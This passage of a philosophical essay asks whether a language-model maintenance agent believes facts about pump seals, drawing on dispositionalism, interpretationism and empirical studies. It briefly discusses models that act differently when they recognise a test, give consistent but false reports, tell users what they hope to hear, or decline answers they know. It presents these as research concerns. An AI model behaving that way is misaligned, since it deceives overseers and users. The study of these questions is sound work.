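Some failures are too widespread to excuse but too limited to show that the belief is absent. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years, readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when talking about a man. She would withdraw the generalisation if such a word came to mind, but usually none does. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is afraid and suspicious when he slouches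 home late with bloodshot eyes.

Schwitzgebel holds that Ellen and Geraldine are *between* believing and not believing. A degree of confidence, such as 60%, would misdescribe them, because each is quite confident in one situation and quite confident of the opposite in another. He also holds that there is no hidden fact about what they really believe. He writes that "the case is closed" once we know how Geraldine would act, think and feel in each situation.

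The agent whose retrieval step finds line 214 for "seals" but misses it for "gaskets" is a good candidate for in-between belief. Saying that the agent believes P may be accurate enough for a technician who always writes "seals", but not for a safety inspector who wants to know whether anyone could ask about the spares and get a wrong answer. Schwitzgebel would advise both to describe what the agent does with each wording and say no more.

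### Do dispositions explain anything?

Representationalists think this account stops before explaining the behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, distinguish failures of storage from failures of access. Someone slowly forgetting a friend's name may still have it in memory but need more time or prompting to reach it. On this view, Geraldine has two contradictory beliefs in separate parts of her memory, and which one is active depends on the situation. The messy behaviour would therefore have a definite explanation, which the word "in-between" does not provide.

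Their distinction fits the maintenance agent even better than it fits people, because an engineer can open the file, see line 214, and watch the search for "gaskets" miss it. Someone who knew all the agent's dispositions would still have this to find out. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, can accept this. He allows that a person may have contradictory representations, but adds that "representation is not belief". To understand a man who defends the equality of the sexes but is surprised when a woman says something clever, we need the details of how he acts in each case. It doesn't help to add that he believes both that the sexes are equal and that they are not. The engineer can likewise repair the search without deciding whether the agent believed P beforehand.

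Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also have experimental evidence. People told to sort a deck of cards into a pile of "spades and clubs" work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to sort out the "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although the two piles contain the same cards. The result is easy to explain if the two groups' beliefs about what they have to do involve different mental sentences, because the second group's sentence contains two negations. A dispositionalist can say that the groups have different dispositions, but that repeats the finding without explaining it.

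In another experiment, from 1959, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time and then asked them to tell others that it had been fun. Those who received $1 for the lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $1 was too little to justify the lie, whereas $20 was enough, so the $1 group reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a science of belief consists of generalisations like this about how beliefs form, persist and change. They add that a disposition cannot produce behaviour by itself, just as a fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. They think the corresponding event in the mind is the activation of a representation.

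Schwitzgebel replies that this is like insisting that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E" because otherwise nothing would explain their behaviour. Something inside them does explain it, but the definition of extraversion need not include a guess about what that is. He considers it unsupported at best to claim that believing P typically involves an internal representation of P. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* adds the "Problem of Causal Specification", the problem of saying which representation is supposed to have caused a given action. When the maintenance agent orders new seals, the cause might be "the spares are the old size", "the spares will not fit" or "nothing in the stockroom fits pump 7".

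For an agent with a log, part of this problem goes away, since the log records which lines the model received, though not what the model did with them. The human experiments give a strong reason to think that human beliefs involve structured representations, but a weaker reason to require the same of every believer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, for example, include discomfort at contrary evidence among the generalisations that characterise belief. An agent that calmly corrected line 214 on seeing the photograph would lack that feature, but it would be strange to count such a sensible response as evidence against its having beliefs.

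### Do beliefs have stereotypes at all?

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that stereotypes do not answer Chisholm's objection. They say dispositionalists choose convenient examples. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to come with typical behaviour because many people like beer. But someone who thought alcohol contaminated a house might throw the beer out or leave.

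The belief that it is 6.30 a.m. is more typical. One person who holds it goes back to sleep, another jumps out of bed to catch a train, and a soldier on a battlefield does something else, so any list of the dispositions would become "horridly disjunctive". Other beliefs, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena, aren't connected with any regular desire for most people. Almost the only disposition to list is that people who believe it will say so if they want to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information, and that how someone uses the information depends on everything else about them. They suggest that defining a belief by its effects is like defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes on various forms of transport.

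A belief can also move from one group to another. Someone may know for years that the rocks under an old tin mine contain lithium, and do nothing about it until industry needs lithium for batteries. P would move in the same way. While pump 7 runs smoothly, P has no bearing on what the agent is trying to do, but it matters a great deal once the seals wear out.

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* comes closest to a reply. Its standard example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone with this belief normally refuses to wear them, but she might wear them to revolt a suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts that disposition as part of the belief too. He accepts that nobody could write down the whole pattern of dispositions, but thinks that ordinary people can extend it whenever a new case comes up.

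That is a good answer to the charge that the exceptions refute the stereotype, but it doesn't explain as well why we find it so easy to extend the pattern. Presumably we work out what the woman would do from what she wants and what she thinks about the dungarees, which is close to the picture that Moore and Botterill defend. Stalnaker's formula may serve a dispositionalist better here. It accounts for the train-catcher's behaviour and the sleeper's with the same belief and no stereotype, and it would account for all three behaviours of the maintenance agent. But one can then no longer test for a single belief without assuming, or testing for, many others.

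### What the agent needs inside

Narrow dispositionalists make no demands on how an agent is built, so long as it has the right dispositions. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on the theories of Stalnaker and Marcus, even a simple *reinforcement learning* agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, could count as having beliefs. It would only need to respond to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. A controller that slows a pump when vibration rises might qualify. It is harder to say whether the controller believes that the bearing is worn, that the pump is shaking, or only that a certain number is high, and unlike the maintenance agent, it can't be asked.

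Wide dispositionalists also require experience. For Schwitzgebel, a system with no conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer, however well it behaved. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this requirement is too strong, because if advanced aliens made contact, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. They also say they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that his account explains more than a narrow one that includes cognitive dispositions. Schwitzgebel does offer a practical reason for including experience, which is that when we ask what a friend believes, we want to know what she feels and silently thinks as well as what she will do. If she praised the dungarees while inwardly loathing them, a description of her outward behaviour would leave out something we care about.

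Counting experience also lets a wide dispositionalist easily credit beliefs to creatures that cannot act on them. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined such creatures, "weather watchers", which have thoughts and hopes about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. To credit them with beliefs, a narrow dispositionalist has to rely on their dispositions to reason, or on what they would do if they could move.

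The case for ignoring an agent's construction rests largely on the example of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he might have no sentences in a language of thought, and perhaps not even a brain. A dispositionalist can grant that nothing could in practice behave like Rudolfo without internal representations, and still hold that they matter only because they support the pattern of behaviour. But the example does not specify what is inside Rudolfo, and most readers probably imagine something complicated.

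Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a giant table. Programmers fill the table with every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. The machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

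Nobody could build the machine, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But a definition of belief is supposed to hold for conceivable cases too. Suppose such a table did the maintenance agent's job for a year. It would say that the spares are the old size, order the new size when the seals wore out, and correct itself when shown the photograph. A dispositionalist who counts only outward behaviour has to accept that the table believes P. Schwitzgebel points out that on such views even a block of balsa wood would be a believer if it somehow always acted like one.

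Requiring dispositions to reason may not exclude the table either. If inferring that the spares will not fit is just going into a state that makes certain later outputs likely, the machine does so whenever it moves to a new place in the table. If inferring means working the conclusion out from premises, the machine never infers anything, but the dispositionalist has then set a requirement for its internal workings. Requiring experience would probably exclude the table, but only given a separate theory of which systems are conscious. So narrow dispositionalists can avoid internal requirements only if they accept that the table has beliefs. The difficulty matters less in practice, because any table that engineers could build would soon run out of entries and fail on unexpected questions.

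### How people will decide that robots believe

Schwitzgebel defends *superficialism*, the view that whether someone believes P depends entirely on facts near the surface, including experience as well as behaviour, and not on brain structure or low-level design. In support, he imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, think and feel alike about plaid dungarees but have very different internal architecture. If we said that Trina "believes" the dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it, we would need a third word for what they have in common, and that would be the useful word. Schwitzgebel thinks that what they share is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

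The argument shows that everyday speakers need a superficial concept of belief, but it does less to show that cognitive scientists need one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that everyday ascriptions of belief may be superficial but deny that belief itself is. The story of Trina and Jordan does not settle that disagreement.

Schwitzgebel expects the question of machine consciousness to remain open for a long time, during which people will still need to describe what machines will do. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which is belief without the requirement of experience. Roughly, a language model believes\* P if it consistently affirms P when asked, often relies on P when relevant, rarely denies P or claims ignorance of it, draws the obvious conclusions when they matter, and keeps doing this until it encounters new evidence. He wants the conditions to be imprecise, and would accept an ascription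 that is good enough for the purpose at hand.

In March 2025 he judged that language models did not meet them in general. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer on whether waffles are better than eggs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes gave contradictory answers about which element lies two places to the right of manganese. On well-known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he found the models stable enough for belief\*. He added that the situation was changing fast, so these examples are weak evidence about later models. The conditions have held up better than his verdict, and researchers can design experiments to test whether a model meets them.

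Schwitzgebel thinks that robots will make such talk nearly unavoidable. Suppose a nursing robot fetches pills from the second drawer, and one night someone moves them. In the morning the robot goes to the second drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. The natural explanation is that it believed the pills were still there. Careful speakers will say "believed\*", but he expects them to drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce. He maintains that in present-day English the robot is at most an in-between believer. Later speakers may say that it "believes" without any sense of stretching the word, and use other terms to argue about whether it is conscious.

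## Testing an agent for the dispositions

A tester has to infer what the maintenance agent is disposed to do from what it does. Creating the right conditions for a disposition to show helps, but the result can still mislead. In an example that *Teleological Dispositions* takes from the philosopher Alexander Bird, someone swallows a poison and then survives by taking the antidote. Philosophers say that the poison's disposition to kill was *masked*, meaning that it was present but something prevented it from showing. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, lists masking among the main reasons philosophers widely reject the idea that having a disposition just means that a certain conditional is true.

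So a single wrong answer about the seals proves little, and neither does a single right one, because the agent may have guessed. Before running any tests, a careful tester writes down the dispositions that should come with the belief and the circumstances that will count as masking. She then asks the agent about the seals in different words, sets it different tasks that involve them, and compares what it says with what it does. She could test a mechanic in the same way, but each step is harder with a language model.

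### Goals that arrive with the prompt

Most entries on the list for line 214 depend on what the agent wants, such as keeping pump 7 running. A tester can usually take a mechanic's wants for granted, but an agent gets its goals from its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein count this among the features that complicate ascribing beliefs and desires to language agents. Training, standing instructions and the user's latest request all influence what the agent does, in no clear order of priority. If it fails to order the new size, it may be wrong about the seals or pursuing a different goal.

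The tester can also use this by setting a different goal in each of two trials, such as keeping pump 7 running and clearing unused stock, and seeing whether the agent acts as a believer in P would both times. Doing so with both goals is better evidence that it believes P than doing so ten times with either one. But the tester needs to check separately that the agent can pursue each goal.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, ran a check of this kind on seven language models from 2024 and 2025. They described a betting market on a fair coin, gave each model $100 and told it how to value its winnings. If the market price implies a 25% chance of heads, heads is underpriced and the model should bet on it. Six models chose the right side in all four versions of the task. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, chose the wrong side in two. The other six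 could evidently follow the instructions, so their later failures are hard to blame on not understanding bets.

It is less clear whether models have more lasting goals. Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence in games, citing experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. After playing the responder, the older of two ChatGPT models made more generous offers as proposer. The newer model's offers stayed the same, but after playing the proposer it asked for less as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can plan around other players, though they don't consider it decisive. Their caution seems right. A model might raise its offer because it had learned what it is like to receive a poor one, or only because its later numbers drifted towards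 the earlier ones in the conversation.

They find coding agents more striking, because these break a large job into parts, test the results and change the plan when something fails. They add that such agents usually begin each session with no memory of the last, which makes it hard to attribute lasting beliefs to them. The maintenance agent has its file, so this difficulty doesn't apply to it.

### Varying the wording and the task

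Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in a question can change a model's answer. People are sensitive to wording too, but few mechanics would change their minds about the size of a part because someone wrote "gaskets" instead of "seals".

An agent's answers can vary even when the wording is identical, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. This variation doesn't rule out a disposition. *Minkish dispositions* argues that a thing can have a disposition that it might not display when triggered. But the variation does mean the tester has to measure rates. She might ask the same question twenty times, count how often the agent gives the old size, and see whether a new wording shifts the count by more than repetition alone would.

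In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a certain condition. A second prompt asked for the same probability but explained how the answer would be scored. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the first prompt did. The answers of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, changed a good deal more. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also found much weaker framing effects in the most capable models. A tester should therefore measure an agent's stability instead of assuming that it is poor.

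Varying the task is more informative than varying the words, because a model might answer every version of a question correctly and never use the answer for anything else. The tester could ask for the size directly, then request a valuation of the usable stock, and in another trial report a worn seal and let the agent act. Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the memory file. Otherwise the agent might record its own answer from the first trial, and later trials would test that new line instead of line 214.

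Asking an agent questions can change its behaviour even if it has no memory file. When Pal and colleagues told models to add a confidence figure to each answer, the models more consistently defended the answers they were confident of and gave up the others. The same problem arises with human subjects, who remember what an experimenter has just asked them. Language models are easier to test in this respect, since the tester can begin each trial in a new conversation.

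### Comparing what models say with what they do

Developers can train a model to sound cautious without making it act cautiously. Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples or ratings) may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. A human mechanic can also lie or misjudge herself, but nobody has trained what she says separately from what she does.

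Pal and colleagues measured the resulting gap in three settings. They estimated a model's confidence by asking it for a number, reading off the probability it gave its answer, or sampling several answers and seeing how far they agreed.

In the first setting, models saw the market price and bet on real forecasting questions that had opened after their training data ended. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market price implies 40% should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Revising their estimates towards the price would not explain these opposite bets, because a partial revision would only make the bet smaller and a full one would leave no reason to bet.

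In another setting, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they had reason to treat as reliable. Pal and colleagues scored each model from −1 to +1 on whether it searched less often as its confidence rose. They didn't set a confidence level below which a model should search. This design suits a dispositionalist because it doesn't require knowing how strongly the model prefers to avoid errors. Most scores were positive but well short of +1, and a few were about zero.

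Finally, the experimenters told each model that its answers were incorrect and recorded which answers it defended. Most models defended confident answers somewhat more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, while the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller models.

A model is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% turn out to be true. Averaged over the settings, calibration correlated only weakly with consistency (0.17). The confidence figures that models stated in words were quite well calibrated but matched their actions worst of the three measures. So even if the maintenance agent's statements about parts are usually correct, a tester can't infer that the agent relies on them.

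*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap when wrong answers carry a penalty. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to their errors, yet they kept answering when they would have done better to abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a closer link between what models reported and what they did. Models answered a question, reported their confidence, and then chose whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence tracked that choice more closely than it tracked whether the answer was correct. The test procedures may partly explain the difference, since Kumaran's models reported and chose within one procedure, whereas Pal and colleagues compared confidence with behaviour in separate interactions.

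### Whether models know more than they say

Yamin and colleagues developed a stricter test. They gave models the details of 200 cases in each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

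Suppose we look only at patients to whom a model gave a 30% chance of heart disease. It diagnosed some of them as ill and others as healthy. If its 30% summed up everything it was using, the two groups should contain the same proportion of sick patients. If more of those it called ill really were ill, its decisions drew on information that the stated figure left out. The condition is

*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*,

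which means that once we know the stated probability *p*, the action *a* tells us nothing more about the patient's true condition *θ*.

The condition failed in all sixteen combinations of task and model. To estimate how serious the failures were, Yamin and colleagues measured how much adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition. The average reduction was 15% for Llama and 5 or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and the two versions of GPT-5. So for the stronger models, the stated probability captured most of what guided their decisions.

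A model could also pass this test by choosing both its probabilities and its actions at random. A further test therefore checks whether actions shift towards those that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six others, it was unclear whether the actions shifted or stayed level. In the last, Llama on childhood fever, they shifted in the opposite direction.

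The results look better than those of Pal and colleagues, but the models are newer and the tasks differ, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the models. Both studies concern degrees of confidence. For a plain belief like P, the equivalent question is whether the agent's orders reflect information about the seals that its answers leave out, or the reverse.

### Training on words can change actions

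Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, provide evidence that training can shape more than what a model says. If it could not, a model's statements would be very weak evidence of what it believes. The study started from cognitive therapy, which holds that a person's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and whether they try. The researchers trained ten openly available models on short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned from about 340 reactions written to reflect one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief.

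The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. They tested only kinds of response missing from the training, such as how the model explained an event or coped with it. Before training, models chose a given belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average, the chance rate. After training, they chose the trained belief's reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Training on emotionally neutral replies did not have this effect.

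Behaviour on unrelated tasks also changed. The training contained no factual questions, but models trained to see themselves as incapable were more likely to answer such questions with "I don't know". They had not lost the knowledge, since the "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about the same number of questions correctly when "I don't know" was not an option. On questions where both versions had shown that they knew the answer, the incapable version still declined to give it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one.

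This makes it harder to treat a model's words as having no bearing on its actions, but it does not show that the models had acquired ordinary beliefs. Wu and colleagues measured 17 behaviours, and only two of their predictions held in all five sets of models they used for these tests. The trained outlook hardly depended on the situation, whereas someone who doubts her competence would presumably show that doubt more at work than among friends. The researchers also did not test whether contrary evidence would weaken the outlook. They use "belief" only for a pattern of responses. A narrow dispositionalist may agree that the word should mean only this, but would want to see more of the pattern. A belief about the size of some seals is also far narrower than a view of oneself, and training might affect the two differently.

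### When the agent fits the wrong seal

Suppose a technician asks about the spares for pump 7, and the agent correctly says they are the old size. When the seals wear out an hour later, the agent sends her a work order to fit one of the spares. It also says, when asked, that the pump now takes only the new size.

The tester should first check whether fitting the wrong seal served some purpose. If the factory was flooding and even a bad seal would slow the leak, the order made sense and is not evidence against the belief. If it served no such purpose, three verdicts are plausible, and each implies different results in further trials.

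| Verdict | Other tasks that depend on the size | The same repair without the suspected obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No belief | Mostly wrong | Fits a spare again |
| In-between belief | Reliably right in some kinds of task and wrong in others | Fits a spare again |
| Masked belief | Right | Orders the new size |

The verdict is *no belief* if the agent can repeat line 214 when asked but does almost nothing else that a believer would do. It might value the useless spares at full price and show no surprise at a photograph of one stamped with the new size. Producing the right sentence is only one of the dispositions on the list and isn't enough for belief by itself.

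The term *in-between belief* fits an agent that consistently uses the information well in stock reports but badly in repairs. A mixed result with only one bad work order doesn't establish this pattern, so the tester has to find out whether the failures recur in the same kind of task.

On the *masked belief* verdict, something prevented the agent from placing the right order. The work order form might accept only parts that are already in stock. If the agent orders the new size as soon as an engineer adds that option, and handles the other tasks correctly, it probably had the belief all along.

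Pal and colleagues raise a similar choice when they discuss their results. They suggest that their ways of measuring confidence may miss whatever confidence the models act on, or that models may have no fixed confidence at all. They think both are probably part of the explanation. The models tended to bet on the same side under two different instructions for valuing their winnings, with a correlation of about 90%. Something fairly stable was guiding the bets, even though it didn't match the confidence the experimenters had measured.

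This suggests that the maintenance agent's actions might express what it believes while something interferes with its words. If it has instructions to quote the file whenever anyone asks about stock, it could say that the spares are the old size but treat them as the new size in everything else it does. Dispositionalism doesn't give sincere-sounding answers more weight than actions, so the tester would have good reason to conclude that the agent believes the spares will fit.

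### Limits on appeals to masking

If a defender of the agent could attribute every failure to some mask, no result could count against the claim that the agent believes P. The defender could equally protect the claim that the agent believes the spares are the *new* size, by attributing its correct answers to a mask. An appeal to masking that protects both claims gives no reason to accept either.

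Yamin and colleagues face the same problem with preferences. They let an agent value outcomes in almost any way, as long as the values depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill. They rule out values that also depend on the evidence *x* in the patient's file, because one could otherwise say that the agent assigns a value of 1 to whatever it actually did on seeing *x* and 0 to everything else. Any record of decisions would then count as perfectly rational, whatever the agent believed about the patients and even if it had no beliefs about them.

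Masks need a similar restriction. Before the trials begin, the tester should list the acceptable masks and say how she will detect each one without relying on the agent's answer. She should excuse a failure only if a listed mask was present and the expected behaviour appears when she removes it. For the work order, she could inspect the form, add the option to order new parts and repeat the repair twenty times. If the agent still fits the spares, she has to count the original failure against the belief.

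In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, for example, someone might have argued that the "incapable" models knew many of the answers but that their training masked this knowledge by making them say "I don't know." This explanation predicted that the models would give correct answers if they could not decline, which could have turned out false. When the researchers removed the option to decline, the correct answers appeared.

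No advance list of masks can be complete. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, reports that C. B. Martin and Bird both doubted that anyone could list every circumstance that might interfere with a disposition. This is a serious difficulty for defining a disposition as what happens when nothing interferes, but a tester doesn't need a complete list. If she discovers a new mask partway through, she can add it to the list and run new trials, but she shouldn't use it to excuse failures in earlier trials.

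It is better to allow masks inside the agent if they pass the same test and are exceptional. Joe's stinginess is inside Joe, and it still excuses his telling guests that there is no beer. A retrieval step that misses line 214 could also be a mask, but not if it misses the line in nine tasks out of ten, because that is how the agent normally works. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside an object can mask its dispositions. According to *On Dispositional Masks*, Randolph Clarke and Simon Kittle think so and Sungho Choi does not. A rule that accepted only external masks would be easy to apply. It would count the company's withdrawal of permission to place orders and exclude the retrieval step, which is part of the candidate believer. But the rule seems too strict for beliefs, because it would also exclude Joe's stinginess.

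This restriction also helps with a reply that Goldstein and Levinstein make on behalf of unstable models. They suggest that a model might have steady beliefs and a steady desire to please the user, so that its changing answers are evidence of lying. Without further detail, this could explain any answer. But if the desire is to please, the answers should change in a predictable direction. The tester can tell the agent that one technician hopes the spares will fit and that another hopes they won't. The explanation gains some support if the agent's answers follow each technician's hopes while its own orders stay correct, and fails if the answers change regardless of those hopes.

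An agent that recognises a test is harder to assess. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out a sufficiently sophisticated agent giving consistent but false reports throughout. People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching, but a language model receives its whole situation as text or other data, which may contain small signs that the situation is artificial. The tester can't remove this mask by asking the agent to ignore it. She can make the trials as much like ordinary work as possible, and compare the agent's behaviour in them with the orders it sends when pump 7 really needs a seal.

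## Interpreting an agent as a believer

Each test of the maintenance agent's dispositions depended on assumptions about things like what the agent wanted or what its words meant. Interpretationists try to settle the agent's beliefs, desires and meanings together, by looking for the assignment of all three that makes the best sense of everything the agent does. They count the agent as believing P if that assignment includes the belief that P. The theory is therefore only as clear as its account of how to find the best assignment, and Davidson, Lewis and Dennett each gave such an account.

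### Davidson's radical interpretation

In the 1970s Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language or opinions. He called her task *radical interpretation*. When the speaker, Kurt, says "Es regnet", she could work out what the words mean if she knew what he believed, and what he believed if she knew what the words meant. Since she knows neither, she must, in a phrase of Davidson's that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, "deliver simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning". She proceeds roughly like this:

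1. She notes which sentences Kurt accepts as true and what is happening at the time. She can often tell that he accepts a sentence before she understands it. He accepts "Es regnet" mostly when rain is falling near him.
2. She assumes that he is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*.
3. She looks for meanings that make most of the sentences he accepts come out true. She starts with the words for "and" and "not", which show up in his patterns of inference. She then takes sentences such as "Es regnet", whose truth changes from one occasion to the next, and leaves everything else until last.
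4. She goes back over the exceptions. If Kurt said "Es regnet" while a gardener was hosing the window, she can keep her translation and put the remark down to a false belief.

Davidson argued that an interpreter has no alternative to charity. Without it, she could decide that "Es regnet" means that the moon is made of cheese and that Kurt believes this whenever he gets wet, and no evidence could count against her.

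A language model has learned from human text, so an interpreter can usually assume that its English words have their ordinary meanings. But the interpreter may still have to choose between attributing false beliefs to the agent and giving its words an unusual meaning. Suppose that the factory's old seals are 40 mm wide and its new ones 45 mm. The agent calls the spares for pump 7 "the old size", yet it sends them to pumps that take 45 mm seals, and they fit. It does the same with every other 45 mm seal in the building. Charity favours saying that "old size" is the agent's name for 45 mm seals, rather than that the agent has dozens of false beliefs about seals and still picks the right one every time. In that case line 214, as the agent uses it, does not express P.

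### Lewis's constraints

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposed six constraints that a correct interpretation has to satisfy as well as possible. The right-hand column applies them to the maintenance agent.

| Constraint | What it requires | In the maintenance agent |
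|---|---|---|
| Charity | The subject believes and wants what someone with its history ought to | A stock count that gives the old size is a reason to ascribe P |
| Rationalization | Its beliefs and desires give it good reasons for what it does | If it orders new seals, it should have beliefs and desires that make this sensible |
| Truthfulness | It normally tries to say only what is true in its language | It reports that the spares are the old size only if it believes that they are |
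| Generativity | Its words get their meanings by fairly simple, uniform rules | "Old size" means the same in every line of the file |
| Manifestation | Its beliefs normally show in what it says | It gives the size when someone asks, unless it has a reason not to |
| Triangle | Its beliefs come out the same in its language and in ours | If its sentence means P, then accepting the sentence and believing P go together |

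Under Davidson's version of charity, the interpreter tries to attribute mostly true beliefs to the subject, whereas under Lewis's, the interpreter tries to attribute the beliefs that the subject's evidence supports. This difference matters for agents. If a careless clerk entered the wrong size in the stock count, Lewis's interpreter would expect the agent to have a false belief about the seals, and would think a true one needed explaining.

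People who look for beliefs inside a model rely on similar constraints. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate and coherent, the model should use it, and it should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works across topics. Accuracy and coherence resemble Davidson's charity, and use resembles rationalization. Uniformity has no obvious counterpart, because an interpreter who starts from behaviour does not read internal representations.

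### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's procedure is less formal, and it works for things that don't speak. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An engineer who takes the *physical stance* would predict the maintenance agent's next order from the electrical state of its processors and the laws of physics, which is impossible in practice. If she takes the *design stance*, she assumes that the agent works as its builders intended. Knowing that the retrieval step matches words, she can predict that it won't retrieve line 214 for a message about "gaskets".

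A technician can take the intentional stance toward an agent without knowing how it works inside. She asks what the agent ought to believe, given the information it has received, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever would best achieve those aims if those beliefs were true. If the agent has read a stock count that says the seals in stock are the old size, and knows that pump 7 takes the new size, she expects it to order new seals. Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that Dennett requires only that the subject be "at least somewhat rational", so an occasional bad order doesn't rule out treating the agent as a believer.

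The intentional stance gives the technician faster predictions but is somewhat less reliable. When it fails, as it does with "gaskets", she can use the design stance, and if a cable has burnt out she needs the physical stance. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

### Whether interpretation makes the believer

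This last claim goes further than an interpretationist needs to. *AI Wellbeing* takes from the philosopher William Child a distinction between *constitutive* and *non-constitutive* interpretationism. On the constitutive version, believing P consists in being interpretable as believing P. On the non-constitutive version, the two merely go together, as having a heart and having kidneys do. Both versions give the same verdict on the maintenance agent. But a constitutive interpretationist can't explain why the agent is so easy to interpret by saying that it has beliefs, because she would be citing a fact to explain itself.

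Christian List takes a weaker position still in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He regards successful interpretation as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive. Having a licence is not the same as being able to drive, and some licence holders can't. On this view, an agent might be easy to interpret as a believer without being one.

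Interpretationists also have to say who the interpreter is. If only actual interpreters counted, a mechanic stranded alone on an island would have no beliefs until a rescuer interpreted her, and two rescuers who interpreted her differently might both be right. Davidson therefore appealed to what a fully informed interpreter could learn. Lewis said he was asking how some facts about Karl, the subject in his example, determine others, not how anyone could find out about him. Talk of an interpreter is then little more than a vivid way of asking which assignment of beliefs fits best.

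Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the relevant conditions as ones that somebody could notice without knowing the believer's internal structure, so an ideal interpreter would not need to open the memory file. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact, including what line 214 says. But Lewis's constraints concern only Karl's history, behaviour and speech, so the line would matter only through its effect on those.

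### Too many solutions

Even an ideal interpreter may find that two very different assignments explain the same behaviour. Suppose the maintenance agent has a small budget of credits and pays 0.7 credits for a ticket. The ticket wins an hour of a visiting fitter's time if P is true and nothing if P is false.

Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to P, and *v* the number of credits the prize is worth to it. Buying the ticket makes sense if *p* × *v* is more than 0.7. The agent might think P 0.8 likely and value the prize at 1, or think P 0.4 likely and value the prize at 2. The ticket is worth 0.8 either way, so we can't tell from the purchase whether the agent thinks P more likely true than false. Finding out the most it would pay for the ticket doesn't help, because that would be 0.8 on both interpretations.

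Frank Ramsey showed in "Truth and Probability" (1926) how further choices can separate them. The interpreter needs an event that the agent regards as equally likely to happen or not, and she has to identify it without assuming anything about *v*. She offers the agent a choice between getting the prize if a coin lands heads and getting it if the coin lands tails. If the agent wants the prize but doesn't care which offer it gets, then, writing *h* for its probability of heads,

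*h* × *v* = (1 − *h*) × *v*,

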